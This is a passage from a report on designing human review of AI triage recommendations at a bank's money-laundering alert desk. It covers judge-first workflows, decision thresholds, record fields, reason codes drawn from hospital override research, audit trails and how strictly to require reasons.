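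Doctors were more willing to change their minds. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested a customised version of GPT-4 with 70 clinicians, who diagnosed written cases. Clinicians scored 75% with conventional resources, 82% when they answered before consulting the AI and 85% when the AI went first. The trial was too small to establish a difference between the last two scores. But clinicians did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, when the AI went first. Those who had answered first improved these decisions in 52 cases after seeing the AI's analysis and made them worse in 12.

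The doctors' results may differ from the radiologists' because of what each group saw after committing to a judgment. The radiologists saw a flag and a percentage, whereas the doctors saw a written comparison of both opinions with criticisms of each. An analyst who sees only "AI disagrees: close" has little reason to reconsider.

The trial also found that the AI copied clinicians when they went first, because it received their answers before giving its own. In a sample of these cases, its output contained all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI had gone first. To avoid this, a bank should generate and store the recommendation before the analyst starts, and should never send the analyst's first judgement to the model that makes it.

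Judging first took the clinicians 688 seconds per case instead of 631, a difference that could be due to chance. The difference grew to 92 seconds and became statistically significant when the researchers excluded six participants who had not followed the instructions. Alerts are usually simpler than these cases, but even 30 extra seconds on each of 1,000 alerts a day would add more than eight hours to the desk's daily work.

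Just reading the evidence first can also weaken the AI's influence. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) showed 278 people Amazon products with customer reviews and an AI summary. The summary moved people's opinions by about 0.9 points on a five-point scale when they saw it before the reviews, and by 0.4 points when they saw it after. The reviews had about the same influence either way. Participants often underestimated how much the summaries had swayed them, so asking analysts whether the AI influenced them is a poor substitute for recording their judgement beforehand.

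However, showing people the evidence before the AI's answer does not necessarily teach them to judge better. In *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), 552 adults practised checking health claims, and 474 returned about eight days later to check new ones without AI. Those who had practised with the evidence first did no better than those who had seen the AI's answer first. The AI was always correct, so the study did not test which group would have caught its mistakes. Kokje et al. (2026) compared the two orders in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* and concluded that the right one depends on the task.

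### How a recommendation moves the reviewer's threshold

Accuracy alone can miss an important effect of showing the recommendation. Reviewers differ in how well they tell suspicious cases from innocent ones, and also in how much evidence they want before calling a case suspicious. Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology, measures these separately. If H is the share of suspicious cases that a reviewer flags and F is the share of innocent cases that they flag by mistake, then:

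- sensitivity, the ability to tell the two apart, is d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)
- the threshold for evidence is c = −½[Z(H) + Z(F)]

Z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A higher c means the reviewer demands more evidence.

An analyst who reviews all 1,000 of the desk's alerts without AI, flagging 84% of the suspicious ones and 16% of the innocent ones, has a sensitivity of 2 and a threshold of 0. They would miss five of the 30 suspicious alerts and needlessly escalate about 155 others. If their threshold rose to 0.5 and their sensitivity stayed the same, they would miss nine suspicious alerts and needlessly escalate 65 others. A manager who tracks only accuracy would see total errors fall by more than half, even though the analyst would be missing nearly twice as many suspicious alerts.

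Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, found that an AI's recommendation can lead people to accept a conclusion on less evidence. They asked 290 people whether a given theme was present in a set of 16 words, some with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. People who received a recommendation had a threshold for accepting a theme that was 0.19 lower than that of people with no AI, or 0.34 lower if the recommendation came with an explanation. People who could use the AI to explore the evidence, without a recommendation, kept roughly the same threshold as those working alone. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. Exploring the evidence took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 with a plain recommendation.

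Participants who knew more about the task had better sensitivity, but their knowledge had no effect on the threshold. Training analysts in laundering techniques may therefore not protect them from the shift in threshold. The direction of that shift at an alert desk is uncertain. The recommendations in the puzzles made people more willing to say that something was there, but 90% of the desk's recommendations are to close the alert, which could make analysts more willing to say that nothing is there.

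### When a first judgement gives little protection

A first judgement is a useful check only if the person knows enough to make one. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people difficult questions on law, medicine and an invented language. Everyone answered alone before discussing the question with a language model, whose own answer was right 75% of the time. People's first answers were right 55% of the time, barely better than guessing, and their final answers 71% of the time, still less often than the model's.

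In a second study by the same team, 106 freelancers rated the possible answers, saw an AI's answer and then spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. The research made them more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong. This is confirmation bias, the habit of favouring information that fits existing beliefs. An analyst who has read "close: seasonal sales" may look up last December's takings, find they match, and never check whether the shop is still open. For a first judgement to help, the analyst should make it after reading the file, not as a quick guess when the alert opens.

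People can also hold on to a first answer too firmly. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) includes a small analysis of 206 disagreements between 27 participants and an AI. Each extra point of confidence in the first answer, on a five-point scale, cut the odds of switching to the AI's answer by 42%, after allowing for whether each answer was correct. This is a reason to record confidence along with the first answer. If an analyst was sure that an alert was suspicious but closed it after seeing the recommendation, a colleague should probably look at it again.

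### DOCUEVAL, a working design

DOCUEVAL is a tool for assessing documents such as grant proposals and research papers against set criteria. Zhang, Lu and Zhu (2025), in *DOCUEVAL*, describe how it makes the reviewer judge first:

1. The reviewer completes an independent evaluation before seeing the AI's results.
2. The tool shows both evaluations side by side and highlights the differences.
3. For each criterion, an "explanation pack" gives the AI's justification, excerpts from the document, and links to the relevant policy or guideline.
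4. The reviewer can annotate the AI's output, mark its reasoning as wrong and explain why.
5. The tool logs the feedback for use in improving later evaluations.

A bank could adapt this to alerts by replacing a paper's criteria with questions about the customer. For the shopkeeper, the questions might be whether the business is still trading, whether the deposits fit its usual income, and whether their timing suggests an attempt to avoid reporting. A side-by-side view would show that the analyst and the AI disagree about one fact, such as whether the shop is open. That is far easier to resolve than a general disagreement over whether to close or escalate the alert.

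Zhang and colleagues say that the explanation pack lets reviewers verify the AI's claims without repeating the whole evaluation, but reviewers have already done a whole evaluation of their own by the time they see it. The pack can therefore speed up the handling of disagreements but not the first reading. The team demonstrated DOCUEVAL by simulating the review of one research paper and did not test whether it helps reviewers catch errors, so it is evidence only that software can make reviewers judge first.

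### What the screen should show

Explanations do not reliably help people notice an AI's mistakes. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) cites research in which explanations made people rely more on the AI's answers, whether correct or incorrect. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) reviews 37 studies and finds many contradictions, which it attributes partly to poorly described tasks and too little testing with the intended users.

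The most useful account of these mixed results is that an explanation helps if it makes checking the AI take less effort than doing the task alone. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) tested this in five studies with 731 people, who solved mazes with an AI's help. Explanations reduced overreliance on the AI when the mazes were hard but not when they were easy, and they worked better when they were easier to follow. Paying people more for correct answers also reduced overreliance.

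By this reasoning, a fluent paragraph on why the shopkeeper's deposits look normal is a poor explanation, because checking it means going through the whole file again. A table with this month's deposits beside last December's, each linked to the original transactions, takes seconds to check. The screen should also make missing evidence obvious, for example by showing that the bank last confirmed the shop's trading status 14 months ago.

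How software displays a confidence score can also sway reviewers. In the experiment by Fogliato and colleagues, a red triangle appeared whenever the AI's confidence reached 60%. Radiologists who saw the AI's answers from the start reported 48% of findings with scores just above that threshold but 20% of those just below it. Among those who judged first, the gap was smaller, at 40% and 25%. If a bank's software turns a score into a coloured label, analysts may react to the colour more than to the number. A score is also useful only if it matches how often the AI is right, so the bank has to check it against past cases.

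Giving reviewers arguments against the recommendation has shown some promise. In the first study by Recchia and colleagues, half of the participants read the model's arguments for both possible answers before discussing the question with it. They were more accurate than the others when the model's own answer was wrong, but the researchers found no significant benefit across all questions. In the second study, half of the freelancers also received a list of research questions written by the AI, and they did no better than the rest (73% against 74%). Experts judged that only about 40% of the suggested questions were likely to help.

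A pointed question to the reviewer may work better than a list. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plans for writing tasks. Asking them to identify the plan's hidden assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without adding to their mental load. Participants found it more helpful to be asked what would happen if a step changed, but that question reduced overreliance less, and asking both brought no clear gain. On the shopkeeper's alert, asking "What must be true for this closure to be right?" could lead the analyst to check that the shop is open.

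### When the AI is more accurate than the reviewer

If the AI is usually right, requiring reviewers to judge first may seem wasteful or even harmful. In an experiment reported in *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), participants knew that the AI was 85% accurate, but one group still followed it less often than the others. When members of that group rejected the AI's answer, their own was right only about 25% of the time. Researchers often treat agreement with an AI as a bias, but Jason Collins, who blogs about behavioural science, argues in *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?* that it may be sensible deference by people who see no clear reason to disagree.

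Suppose that analysts at the alert desk, judging alone, would spot half of the six wrong closures but would also wrongly suspect 5% of the 894 correct ones. They would catch three laundering cases but open about 45 needless investigations, or 15 for each catch. By comparison, the AI's own escalations include only about three needless ones for each suspicious alert. Showing analysts the recommendation afterwards is supposed to remove most of the 45, but if they changed their minds as rarely as the veterinary radiologists did, it would remove only about two.

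Whether catching one more case justifies 15 investigations depends on how serious the bank thinks a missed case is, which average accuracy does not measure. The AI's advantage also depends on what information it has. Collins discusses an experiment in which participants had three facts that the AI lacked, so their judgement could improve on the AI's. The analyst who knows that the shop shut in March is in the same position. The case for a separate human judgement on every alert is much weaker when the AI has read everything the analyst can read.

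But a bank can't know which situation it is in unless it has some judgements that the AI did not influence. It could collect these on a random sample of alerts and let analysts see the recommendation before they judge the rest. If analysts in the sample rarely noticed anything the AI had missed, the bank would have good reason to stop requiring a first judgement on every file.

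## Which fields and reason codes the record should contain

A bank can compare an analyst's first judgement with the AI's recommendation only if its software stores the two separately. If the record has only a "decision" box and a comment, nobody can tell later which part came from the analyst and which from the AI. The record therefore needs several fields, most of which the software can fill in. The reason field is the hardest to design. Hospitals have found that a bad list of reasons can produce millions of entries that explain almost nothing.

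### One alert, field by field

The table shows a full record for the shopkeeper's alert at the invented desk. The analyst judged the file before seeing the AI's recommendation and then kept to that judgement.

| Field | Entry | Question it answers | Filled in by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case | Alert 0412; rule for repeated cash deposits below $10,000 | Which alert is this, and why does it exist? | Software |
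| Model version | Triage model 3.2, instructions 14, bank policy of 1 October | What exactly produced the recommendation? | Software |
| AI's recommendation | Close, 91% confidence; "deposits match last December's takings" | What did the AI propose, and on what grounds? | AI, at 09:40 |
| Evidence opened | Transaction list, customer profile, business register | What did the analyst look at? | Software |
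| Own assessment | Escalate | What did the analyst think before seeing the AI's answer? | Analyst |
| Confidence | 80% | How sure was the analyst at that point? | Analyst |
| Final disposition | Escalate | What did the bank do? | Analyst |
| Reason code | Customer information out of date | Which fact decided it? | Analyst |
| Free text | "Register: shop closed 14 March. Source of cash unknown." | What are the details of that fact? | Analyst |
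| Times | Opened 10:02:10, assessment locked 10:06:20, recommendation shown 10:06:21, finished 10:07:30 | In what order did things happen, and how long did they take? | Software |
| Reviewer | Analyst 27 | Who is answerable for the decision? | Software |
| Approver | None required for an escalation | Did anyone else have to agree, and did they? | Software |

The analyst makes five entries, and only the free text needs much typing.

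The table has no "override" field because the software can detect overrides by comparing the AI's recommendation with the final disposition. It should also compare the final disposition with the analyst's own first assessment. An analyst who was suspicious at first but closed the case after seeing the AI recommend closing it has not overridden the AI, yet that decision probably needs explaining more than any other. The software should ask for a reason whenever either comparison shows a difference.

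With a language model, the version field has to identify the model, its written instructions and the policies it reads, because the bank can change the AI's behaviour by editing the instructions or policies without installing anything new. If someone later discovers that an alert was wrongly closed, the bank can use this field to find every other alert that the same combination handled.

The evidence field should point to the documents as they stood that morning. If a colleague updates the customer profile a week later to show that the shop has shut, anyone who then opens the live profile would think the AI had ignored that fact, when the bank had never given it to the AI. The log shows which documents an analyst opened, but it can't show that the analyst read them. It is better evidence of neglect, because an analyst who never opened the transaction list can't have checked the transactions.

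The confidence field should specify what the analyst is rating. Otherwise, "80%" could mean that the analyst is 80% sure of the chosen disposition or that the alert is 80% likely to be suspicious, and when the analyst closes an alert, these meanings are nearly opposite. The desk in this example asks, "How sure are you that your disposition is right?" An approver's entry should state whether the approver read the file or only checked that the form was complete. If the approver reports having read the file, the software should also log what they opened.

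### Correcting a record without erasing it

When someone corrects a field, the software should keep the original entry and add a new one with the field's name, the old and new values, the person, the time and the reason for the change. For example, if the analyst had mistakenly entered "14 May" as the date the shop closed, that entry would stay in the record. Searches can show the corrected value by default as long as the original is one click away. FDA rules already require something similar for drug companies' electronic records.

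Information found after an escalation belongs in a separate outcome field because it doesn't make the original record wrong. If an investigator learns in January that the shop reopened on another street, the December record is still accurate about what the analyst knew. Changing the reason code would erase the bank's only evidence of why the analyst escalated.

An audit trail protects against careless changes, but an administrator with access to the database might still alter an old entry without leaving a trace. Seck (2026), in *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI*, proposes a hash chain as a defence. A hash is a short code that software calculates from a piece of text, and changing one letter of the text gives a completely different hash. In a chain, each entry's hash also depends on the hash before it:

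hₙ = SHA-256(entryₙ, hₙ₋₁)

SHA-256 is a standard function for calculating hashes. If somebody changes entry 50, its hash no longer matches the stored one. Recalculating that hash breaks the match at entry 51, so to hide the change they would have to recalculate every later hash as well. An administrator who controls the whole database could do that, so the bank should regularly send the latest hash to an outside auditor or somewhere else the administrator can't alter it. The chain makes tampering detectable but doesn't prevent it, and it doesn't show whether an entry was true when it was recorded.

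Seck designed the ledger for AI systems that help with decisions such as appeals against an insurer's refusal to pay for treatment. The accompanying benchmark used 11 appeals to measure the accuracy of the decisions and whether errors reached a human, so it did not test the ledger. The paper's more useful idea for a bank is that an explanation should record the reasoning as it happens, rather than summarise it afterwards. For the analyst, that means choosing a reason before the case closes, because reasons typed in a batch at the end of a shift would be reconstructions.

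### What banks already know about override codes

Lenders have sorted overrides by reason for decades. A lender that uses credit scores sets a cut-off below which it normally refuses credit. A "low-side" override approves somebody below the cut-off, and a "high-side" override refuses somebody above it. OCC's *Credit Scoring Models* (1997), guidance for examiners of national banks, gave three grounds for doing either:

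- **Policy:** the bank has a special rule for certain kinds of application.
- **Information:** somebody knows a fact that the model does not use, such as a large deposit at the bank.
- **Intuition:** somebody has what the guidance called a "gut feeling".

The OCC recommended a special report that tracked every override by its reason, to check whether staff were following policy and how the overrides turned out. It wanted banks to phase out overrides they could not show to be effective. FDIC's *Underwriting and Loan Approval Process* (2007), a chapter of a manual for examiners of credit-card lenders, uses the same three categories.

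The OCC rescinded this guidance in April 2026. The scheme was sensible and a bank can still copy it, but should not present it to an examiner as current OCC guidance.

Two features of the scheme are worth copying. The first is that the OCC calculated the low-side rate as a share of applicants below the cut-off and the high-side rate as a share of those above it, so that a large group would not obscure the rate in a small one. Suppose that analysts at the alert desk escalate 10 of the 900 recommended closures and close 50 of the 100 recommended escalations. The combined override rate is 6%, which describes neither group. The separate rates, about 1% and 50%, show that analysts rarely override the AI when it recommends closing an alert.

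The reason codes should also include one for intuition, even though a hunch is hard to check. Without it, an analyst who has a hunch and no suitable code will either pick a false one or drop the matter. At the alert desk, it makes sense to accept a hunch as grounds for escalating an alert, which only adds an investigation, but not for closing one that the AI recommends escalating. The bank should then monitor how analysts use the code, because hunches about customers carry a risk of discrimination. In lending, the OCC told examiners to look particularly at overrides for signs of it, by comparing applicants who had similar scores but were treated differently.

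The risk from overrides can also add up. According to the FDIC, exceptions to lending policy that look harmless individually can together increase risk considerably. An absence of exceptions, it adds, may mean that the policy is too vague to set limits. *Scoring and Modeling*, another chapter of the FDIC manual, compares a high volume of overrides to having no cut-off at all.

The comparison with lending is limited because a bank seldom learns whether it was right to close an alert, whereas a lender finds out within a couple of years whether a risky borrower paid. The bank therefore cannot rank its closing reasons by results. It can only check later whether the stated reason was true, which requires a reason that could be true or false.

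### How lists of reasons fail

Nearly all the large studies of reason lists are about rule-based hospital systems, but choosing a reason from a menu in the middle of other work is much the same task at a bank.

At the two Riyadh hospitals that Alsaidan and colleagues studied, 43.4% of overrides carried the menu code "physician approved override", and doctors selected no reason for another 37.7%. The other codes included "physician clinical judgement", "physician addressed" and "physician previously reviewed". No code on the menu identified a fact about the patient or the drug. About 99% of the overrides therefore had either no reason or a code recording only that somebody had looked at the warning or approved the order, which the override already implied.

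Even the more specific codes were unreliable. Doctors chose "physician reviewed drug interaction" 329,606 times but overrode only 310,096 drug interaction warnings, so at least 19,510 of those entries must have been for other kinds of warnings.

Free-text comments rarely supplied the missing information. After removing the nonsense characters, about 4,300 readable comments remain, or one for every thousand overrides. Some only repeated the menu ("allowed by doctor"). Others were useful, such as a note that a patient was struggling with refills due on different dates, which explains why the doctor appeared to order a drug twice. Duplicate drugs caused most of the warnings, so a code for mismatched refill dates might have been valuable.

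The menus in US hospitals often had the opposite fault. Wright, McEvoy and colleagues (2019), in *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records*, collected 2.8 million overrides of drug interaction warnings from ten organisations in 2016. The organisations offered 177 different reasons between them, 89 of which had nothing to do with drug interactions, such as "Patient is NOT pregnant". Doctors chose these irrelevant reasons 84,911 times. Many organisations used one list for every type of warning, in some cases because their software allowed only one.

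The lists ranged from three codes to 100. Wright and colleagues suspect that people faced with a long list choose at random or take the top item. At the organisation with 100 codes, doctors gave a reason for only 12% of overrides where it was optional. But doctors at two organisations with three codes each gave a reason for 8% and 82% of overrides respectively, a difference that the length of the list cannot explain.

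Reviewers often choose "other" instead of a specific reason. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013) examined 496 overrides in primary-care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals. They sampled the 62 clinicians who overrode most often, so the figures do not describe a typical clinician. These clinicians chose "other" for 19.7% of the overrides. The screen prompted them to explain that choice in a text box, but they did so for only 3.6% of all overrides, which left 80 marked "other" with no explanation.

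The researchers then read the patients' notes and found a possible reason in 70 of those 80 cases. In 47 of them, a doctor had already prescribed the two drugs together, and the menu had a code for that, "patient has already tolerated combination". So heavy use of "other" does not prove that a list lacks codes, because people may not be reading the list.

### Codes that promise something

Many lists of reason codes fail in a less obvious way, because their codes describe what the user intends to do next. In the kidney-disease trial of *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, software advised primary-care doctors to prescribe for patients whose blood pressure was too high. The doctors overrode this advice 742 times, and in 661 cases (89%) they chose a code that began with "will": repeat the measurement, review the chart, discuss with the patient or order a different dose. These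 codes help a colleague who takes over the patient, but they are little use to the people who maintain the software because they don't explain why the doctor rejected the advice.

The doctors' 98 typed comments often did explain it. One doctor wrote that the patient's blood pressure was excellent at home. Another wrote that the patient did not have kidney disease, and several said that a specialist was managing the condition. Somebody can verify each of these facts, and each calls for a different fix. The software may need home readings, a better way to identify kidney disease, or a way to send the alert to the right doctor.

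The same menu had a "remind me next visit" option, which did not require a reason. Doctors used it for 14.6% of alerts, and some chose it again at the next visit. If an alert desk lets analysts postpone a case, the record should show each postponement. Otherwise, analysts can avoid a difficult alert for weeks and the record will not show it.

Override reasons that state what the doctor intends to do are common elsewhere too. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 hospital studies and found that the most common reasons were "will monitor" and "patients have tolerated before". In *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, which covers 6,551 overrides at one hospital, doctors chose "will monitor" for 33% and "would adjust the dose" for 27%.

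Slight and colleagues checked whether clinicians kept such promises. In 121 cases, the override was medically reasonable and the clinician had chosen "will monitor as recommended", but the patient's chart showed that monitoring took place in only 43 (35.5%). Clinicians' statements that the patient had already tolerated the combination were much more often supported. In 63 of 78 such cases, the patient had been taking the newer drug long enough for the researchers to accept the claim.

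Making follow-up tests easier to order does not seem to ensure that doctors do the monitoring they promise. Wright and colleagues recommend letting doctors order a test directly from the warning, instead of relying on them to remember it. But clinicians in the Harvard practices could already order follow-up tests when they overrode a warning, and most of the promised monitoring still did not happen.

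At a bank, the equivalent code is "will monitor account", entered when an analyst closes an alert. It sounds responsible but doesn't commit anyone to monitoring the account. If the desk wants to offer this code, choosing it should automatically create a task with a date and an owner, and the record should later show whether the owner completed it. Codes that pass responsibility to someone else need similar treatment. Wright and colleagues found "defer to pharmacist" on some menus, although the software did not necessarily notify the pharmacist. An analyst who closes an alert because "the relationship manager confirmed the business" should have to name the manager, who should then receive a request to confirm it.

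### Building a list for the alert desk

Reason codes are best drawn from the explanations people write when they have no list to choose from. *Development of an algorithm to assess appropriateness of overriding alerts* (2015) describes how a pharmacist and a physician sorted doctors' comments on warnings about drugs outside the hospital's approved list. The doctors had given more than 1,150 different reasons, which fitted into nine categories. Agreement between the two sorters was 0.989 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. Busy analysts choosing from a menu would agree less often, but the result suggests that many different explanations can be based on a small number of facts.

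A bank could collect free-text reasons for a few hundred alerts, group them into draft reason codes, and then have two analysts separately code the same 100 files. If the analysts often choose different codes for the same file, the codes probably overlap, and the bank should merge or reword them.

The invented desk might end up with this list:

| Disposition | Code | What a checker would open |
|---|---|---|
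| Close | Payment matches documented invoice | The invoice and the payment |
| Close | Cash fits the takings of a business confirmed open | Earlier deposits and recent proof of trading |
| Close | Money moved between the customer's own accounts | Ownership records for both accounts |
| Close | Earlier review covered the same activity | The earlier case |
| Escalate | Customer information out of date | The newer source that contradicts the profile |
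| Escalate | No document explains the source of the money | The customer's file |
| Escalate | Deposits appear sized to avoid cash reporting | Dates and amounts of the deposits |
| Escalate | Experience suggests a problem | The analyst's note |
| Either | Other | The analyst's note |

The software should show only the codes for the disposition that the analyst has chosen. That leaves five options on the screen, which a person can read in a few seconds. At five seconds each, coding all 900 recommended closures would take 75 minutes a day, compared with 15 hours for writing a one-minute note on each.

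A good reason code records a finding that a colleague can check against the file. For "Payment matches documented invoice", the colleague can open the invoice and compare the amounts. "Reviewed and approved" is true whenever an analyst selects it, regardless of what the file contains. It adds no information about the customer, the analyst or the AI, because the record already shows who reviewed the alert and what they decided.

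A well-worded code can also prompt a check. An analyst who wants to close the shopkeeper's alert because the deposits match last year's has to choose "cash fits the takings of a business confirmed open". To choose it honestly, the analyst needs recent proof that the shop is trading, and would discover while looking for it that the shop shut in March. A vaguer code, such as "activity consistent with profile", would let the analyst repeat the AI's mistake.

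Some reason codes will always overlap. The shopkeeper's alert fits both "customer information out of date" and "no document explains the source of the money". The desk needs a rule for choosing between them, such as using the code for the fact that would change the decision if it were false. If the shop were still open, last year's takings would explain the cash and the analyst would probably close the alert, so "customer information out of date" is the right code. The analyst can put the other reason in the note.

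"Other" has to stay on the list, or analysts with an unusual case will choose a wrong code. A supervisor should read a sample of these entries each month alongside the files, since the Harvard results show that no one can tell from the label alone whether a code is missing or the analyst was inattentive. If the same new fact keeps appearing, the bank should add a code for it. The bank should then keep the old list with its dates, because a sudden fall in the use of one reason may only mean that a new code has replaced it.

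### Codes, free text or both

Codes are quick to enter and easy to count, while free text can hold facts that the designer did not anticipate. There is some evidence that a menu also produces better reasons. *Design and Evaluation of an Electronic Override Mechanism for Medication Alerts* (Russ, Chen and colleagues, 2015) describes a test in which 20 prescribers worked through simulated warnings with two designs, one with a text box and one with a menu of reasons. The prescribers gave significantly more clinically appropriate reasons with the menu and rated it more efficient. However, the researchers had also changed the timing and navigation, so the menu may not explain all of the improvement. Three prescribers misread the new design and thought they could not override the warning.

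A menu of reason codes can also make a review look more careful than it was. A reviewer who would have typed "ok" in a text box may pick a plausible code because it is there. Codes alone would hide this, which is one argument for adding a short note with a detail the menu does not supply, such as the invoice number or the date the shop closed.

People also enter information in free-text fields that does not belong there. Wright and colleagues chose not to collect typed comments because their earlier work suggested that these often contained confidential patient information and sometimes passwords. An alert reviewer's notes may mention a confidential suspicious activity report. Staff who count reason codes for a monthly report rarely need to see the notes, so the bank can restrict access to the notes more tightly than access to the codes.

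For most alerts, a code with one short factual note is the best compromise, because people can search the records by code and use the note to check them. The bank could drop the note on routine closures if the software can attach the evidence automatically, for example by linking the invoice the analyst had open. The codes "Other" and "experience suggests a problem" are useless without a note. But adding a text box is not enough, since the Riyadh hospitals also combined a menu with a text prompt and got very little from it. The bank also has to decide how strongly the software should enforce filling in the note.

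### What the AI may fill in

If the AI writes the note for a disposition, the analyst only has to sign it. This saves perhaps 20 seconds of typing but removes the main evidence that the analyst thought about the case. AI drafting saves much more time on a long report, because the AI has already processed the file and writes well.

Suppose the AI drafts this note on the shopkeeper: "I compared the deposits with last December's takings and found them consistent." An analyst in a hurry signs it, but the evidence log shows that the analyst never opened last December's statement. When doctors in Riyadh typed nonsense, a reader could at least see that they had not given a reason, but anyone who reads only this fluent note will think the alert was carefully reviewed.

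AI-drafted notes also make disagreeing more work than agreeing. If the AI recommends closing an alert and writes the supporting note, an analyst who agrees has nothing to write, while one who disagrees must delete the note and start again. If the bank later uses these notes to improve the AI, it will partly be training the model on text the model wrote, labelled as human judgement.

Reviewers can accept a default by mistake. In the kidney-disease trial reported in *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, alerts came with a drug order already ticked. Doctors appear to have signed the order by mistake in four cases, which were discovered after the patients raised them. One patient had noticed an unfamiliar drug on a visit summary. Four is a small number, but a compliance alert desk has no patient to notice such mistakes.

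A bank can avoid most of these problems by deciding separately who or what fills in each field. The software can fill in what it observes directly, including the case number, the times, the names and the documents opened. The AI can enter its own recommendation in a field that carries its name and that the analyst cannot edit. That field can have several parts. In Seck's design, for example, the step that investigates a case has separate outputs for the finding, the explanations it tested and the evidence it lacked. On the shopkeeper's alert, "missing: proof of trading in the past 14 months" would have helped the analyst more than a polished paragraph.

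The fields for the analyst's own assessment, confidence, final disposition, reason code and note should all start empty. The AI should not preselect a reason code or list its suggested code first, since either would turn the reason into another recommendation to accept. Once the analyst has written something, the AI can safely help, for example by correcting the spelling or pointing out that "shop shut in March" does not fit the code "payment matches documented invoice". The software should keep both the analyst's original words and the edited version.

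Once the analyst has escalated the alert, the AI can draft the longer summary for the investigator. By then the record contains the analyst's reason in their own words, so the investigator can compare the draft with it.

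## How strictly the interface should enforce a reason

Requiring a reason for an action adds an entry to the record, but it also discourages the action, because giving a reason takes effort. Hospitals usually want both effects when they ask doctors to explain a departure from a guideline. A bank that asks analysts for a reason only when they disagree with the AI gets a record of overrides, but it also discourages overriding. Deciding how strictly to require reasons therefore partly means deciding which mistakes to discourage.

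### From an optional comment to a second person's approval

| Requirement | What it prevents | How people get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Optional comment | Losing a fact that the analyst wants to pass on | They leave it empty |
| Required code | Finishing a case with no stated reason | They pick the vaguest code, or the one at the top |
| Required text | Giving a reason with no details of the case | They type a full stop, or paste the same sentence every time |
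| Required text that colleagues can read | Giving a reason that the writer would be embarrassed to defend | They use a stock phrase that nobody can dispute |
| Second person's approval | Acting alone on a mistake | They choose the disposition that needs no approval, or find an approver who signs without reading |

People who work around a requirement often have a practical reason. Blijleven, Koelemeijer and colleagues (2017), in *Workarounds Emerging From Electronic Health Record System Usage*, filmed the screens of 47 doctors, nurses and clerks at a Dutch university hospital and identified 15 causes of workarounds. One was "enforced data entry", where the software required a fact that neither the user nor the patient knew. Another was a missing option, as when a doctor who wanted to prescribe 3.75 mg of a steroid could choose only 2.5 mg or 5 mg.

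An alert desk could easily create the same problem with a required field for the date when the bank last confirmed that a business was open. An analyst who can't find the date has to make one up to finish the case. An "unknown" option removes that need, and a supervisor can count how often analysts use it. Without that option, the bank may never learn about the problem, because people who have worked around a fault tend to stop reporting it.

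*Efficacy and unintended consequences of hard-stop alerts in electronic health record systems* (Powers, Shiffman and colleagues, 2018) reviews studies of the strictest hospital alerts, and TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care* describes some workarounds from that review. In one study, users avoided a note template because it forced them to state the purpose of a patient's chemotherapy. In another, the researchers suspected that staff entered false values to avoid triggering the alert. Many users of a compulsory pain assessment took the fastest route through it, even when that produced contradictory records. False entries are worse than empty fields because anyone who searches the records later will count them as true.

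### How extra effort changes the decision

A short calculation shows why the effort matters even when it is small. Let:

- q be the reviewer's probability that the AI's recommendation is wrong
- V be the value of correcting an error
- W be the cost of a mistaken override
- d be the extra effort of overriding, compared with accepting

If accepting the recommendation counts as zero, overriding brings a gain of V with probability q and a loss of W with probability 1 − q. It costs d either way. The reviewer therefore overrides when

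qV − (1 − q)W − d > 0

which rearranges to

q > (W + d) / (V + W)

Suppose V is 10 and W is 2. If overriding takes no extra effort, the threshold is 2/12, or 17%. If a form raises d to 3, the threshold becomes 5/12, or 42%. Now suppose an analyst sees that the business register lists the shopkeeper's shop as closed. The analyst knows the register is often out of date and puts the chance that the AI is wrong at 30%. The analyst would escalate the alert without the form but close it with the form, despite holding the same opinion of the case.

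This is worse because errors are rare. At the invented desk, one recommended closure in 150 is wrong, which is a sensible starting probability before the analyst opens the file. To reach the 17% threshold, the analyst needs evidence that is about 30 times as likely to appear in a wrong closure as in a correct one. Reaching 42% requires evidence that is about 106 times as likely. Proof that the shop has shut might meet both thresholds, but a slightly odd pattern of deposits might meet only the lower one.

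V and W are the analyst's own values, which may differ greatly from the bank's. A laundering case that the analyst misses will probably never come to light, while a needless escalation annoys an investigator the same week. Such an analyst might set V at 4 and W at 3. The threshold is then 43% without the form and 86% with it. If d is greater than V, the threshold exceeds 100%, and the analyst will not override the AI even when certain that it is wrong.

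Real analysts don't do this arithmetic, and the model leaves out a possible benefit of the form, since writing a reason may make someone reconsider and change q. But the model does predict the direction of the effect, which is that extra effort on one side should reduce both correct and mistaken overrides.

### When only a mistaken override is costly

Effort is not the only thing that can discourage an override. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, model a person who suffers an extra loss after departing from a recommendation, but only if the departure proves wrong. One of their examples is a judge who releases a defendant against an algorithm's advice and gets into trouble when the defendant commits another crime. If Δ stands for that extra loss, the threshold in the symbols used above is

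q > (W + Δ) / (V + W + Δ)

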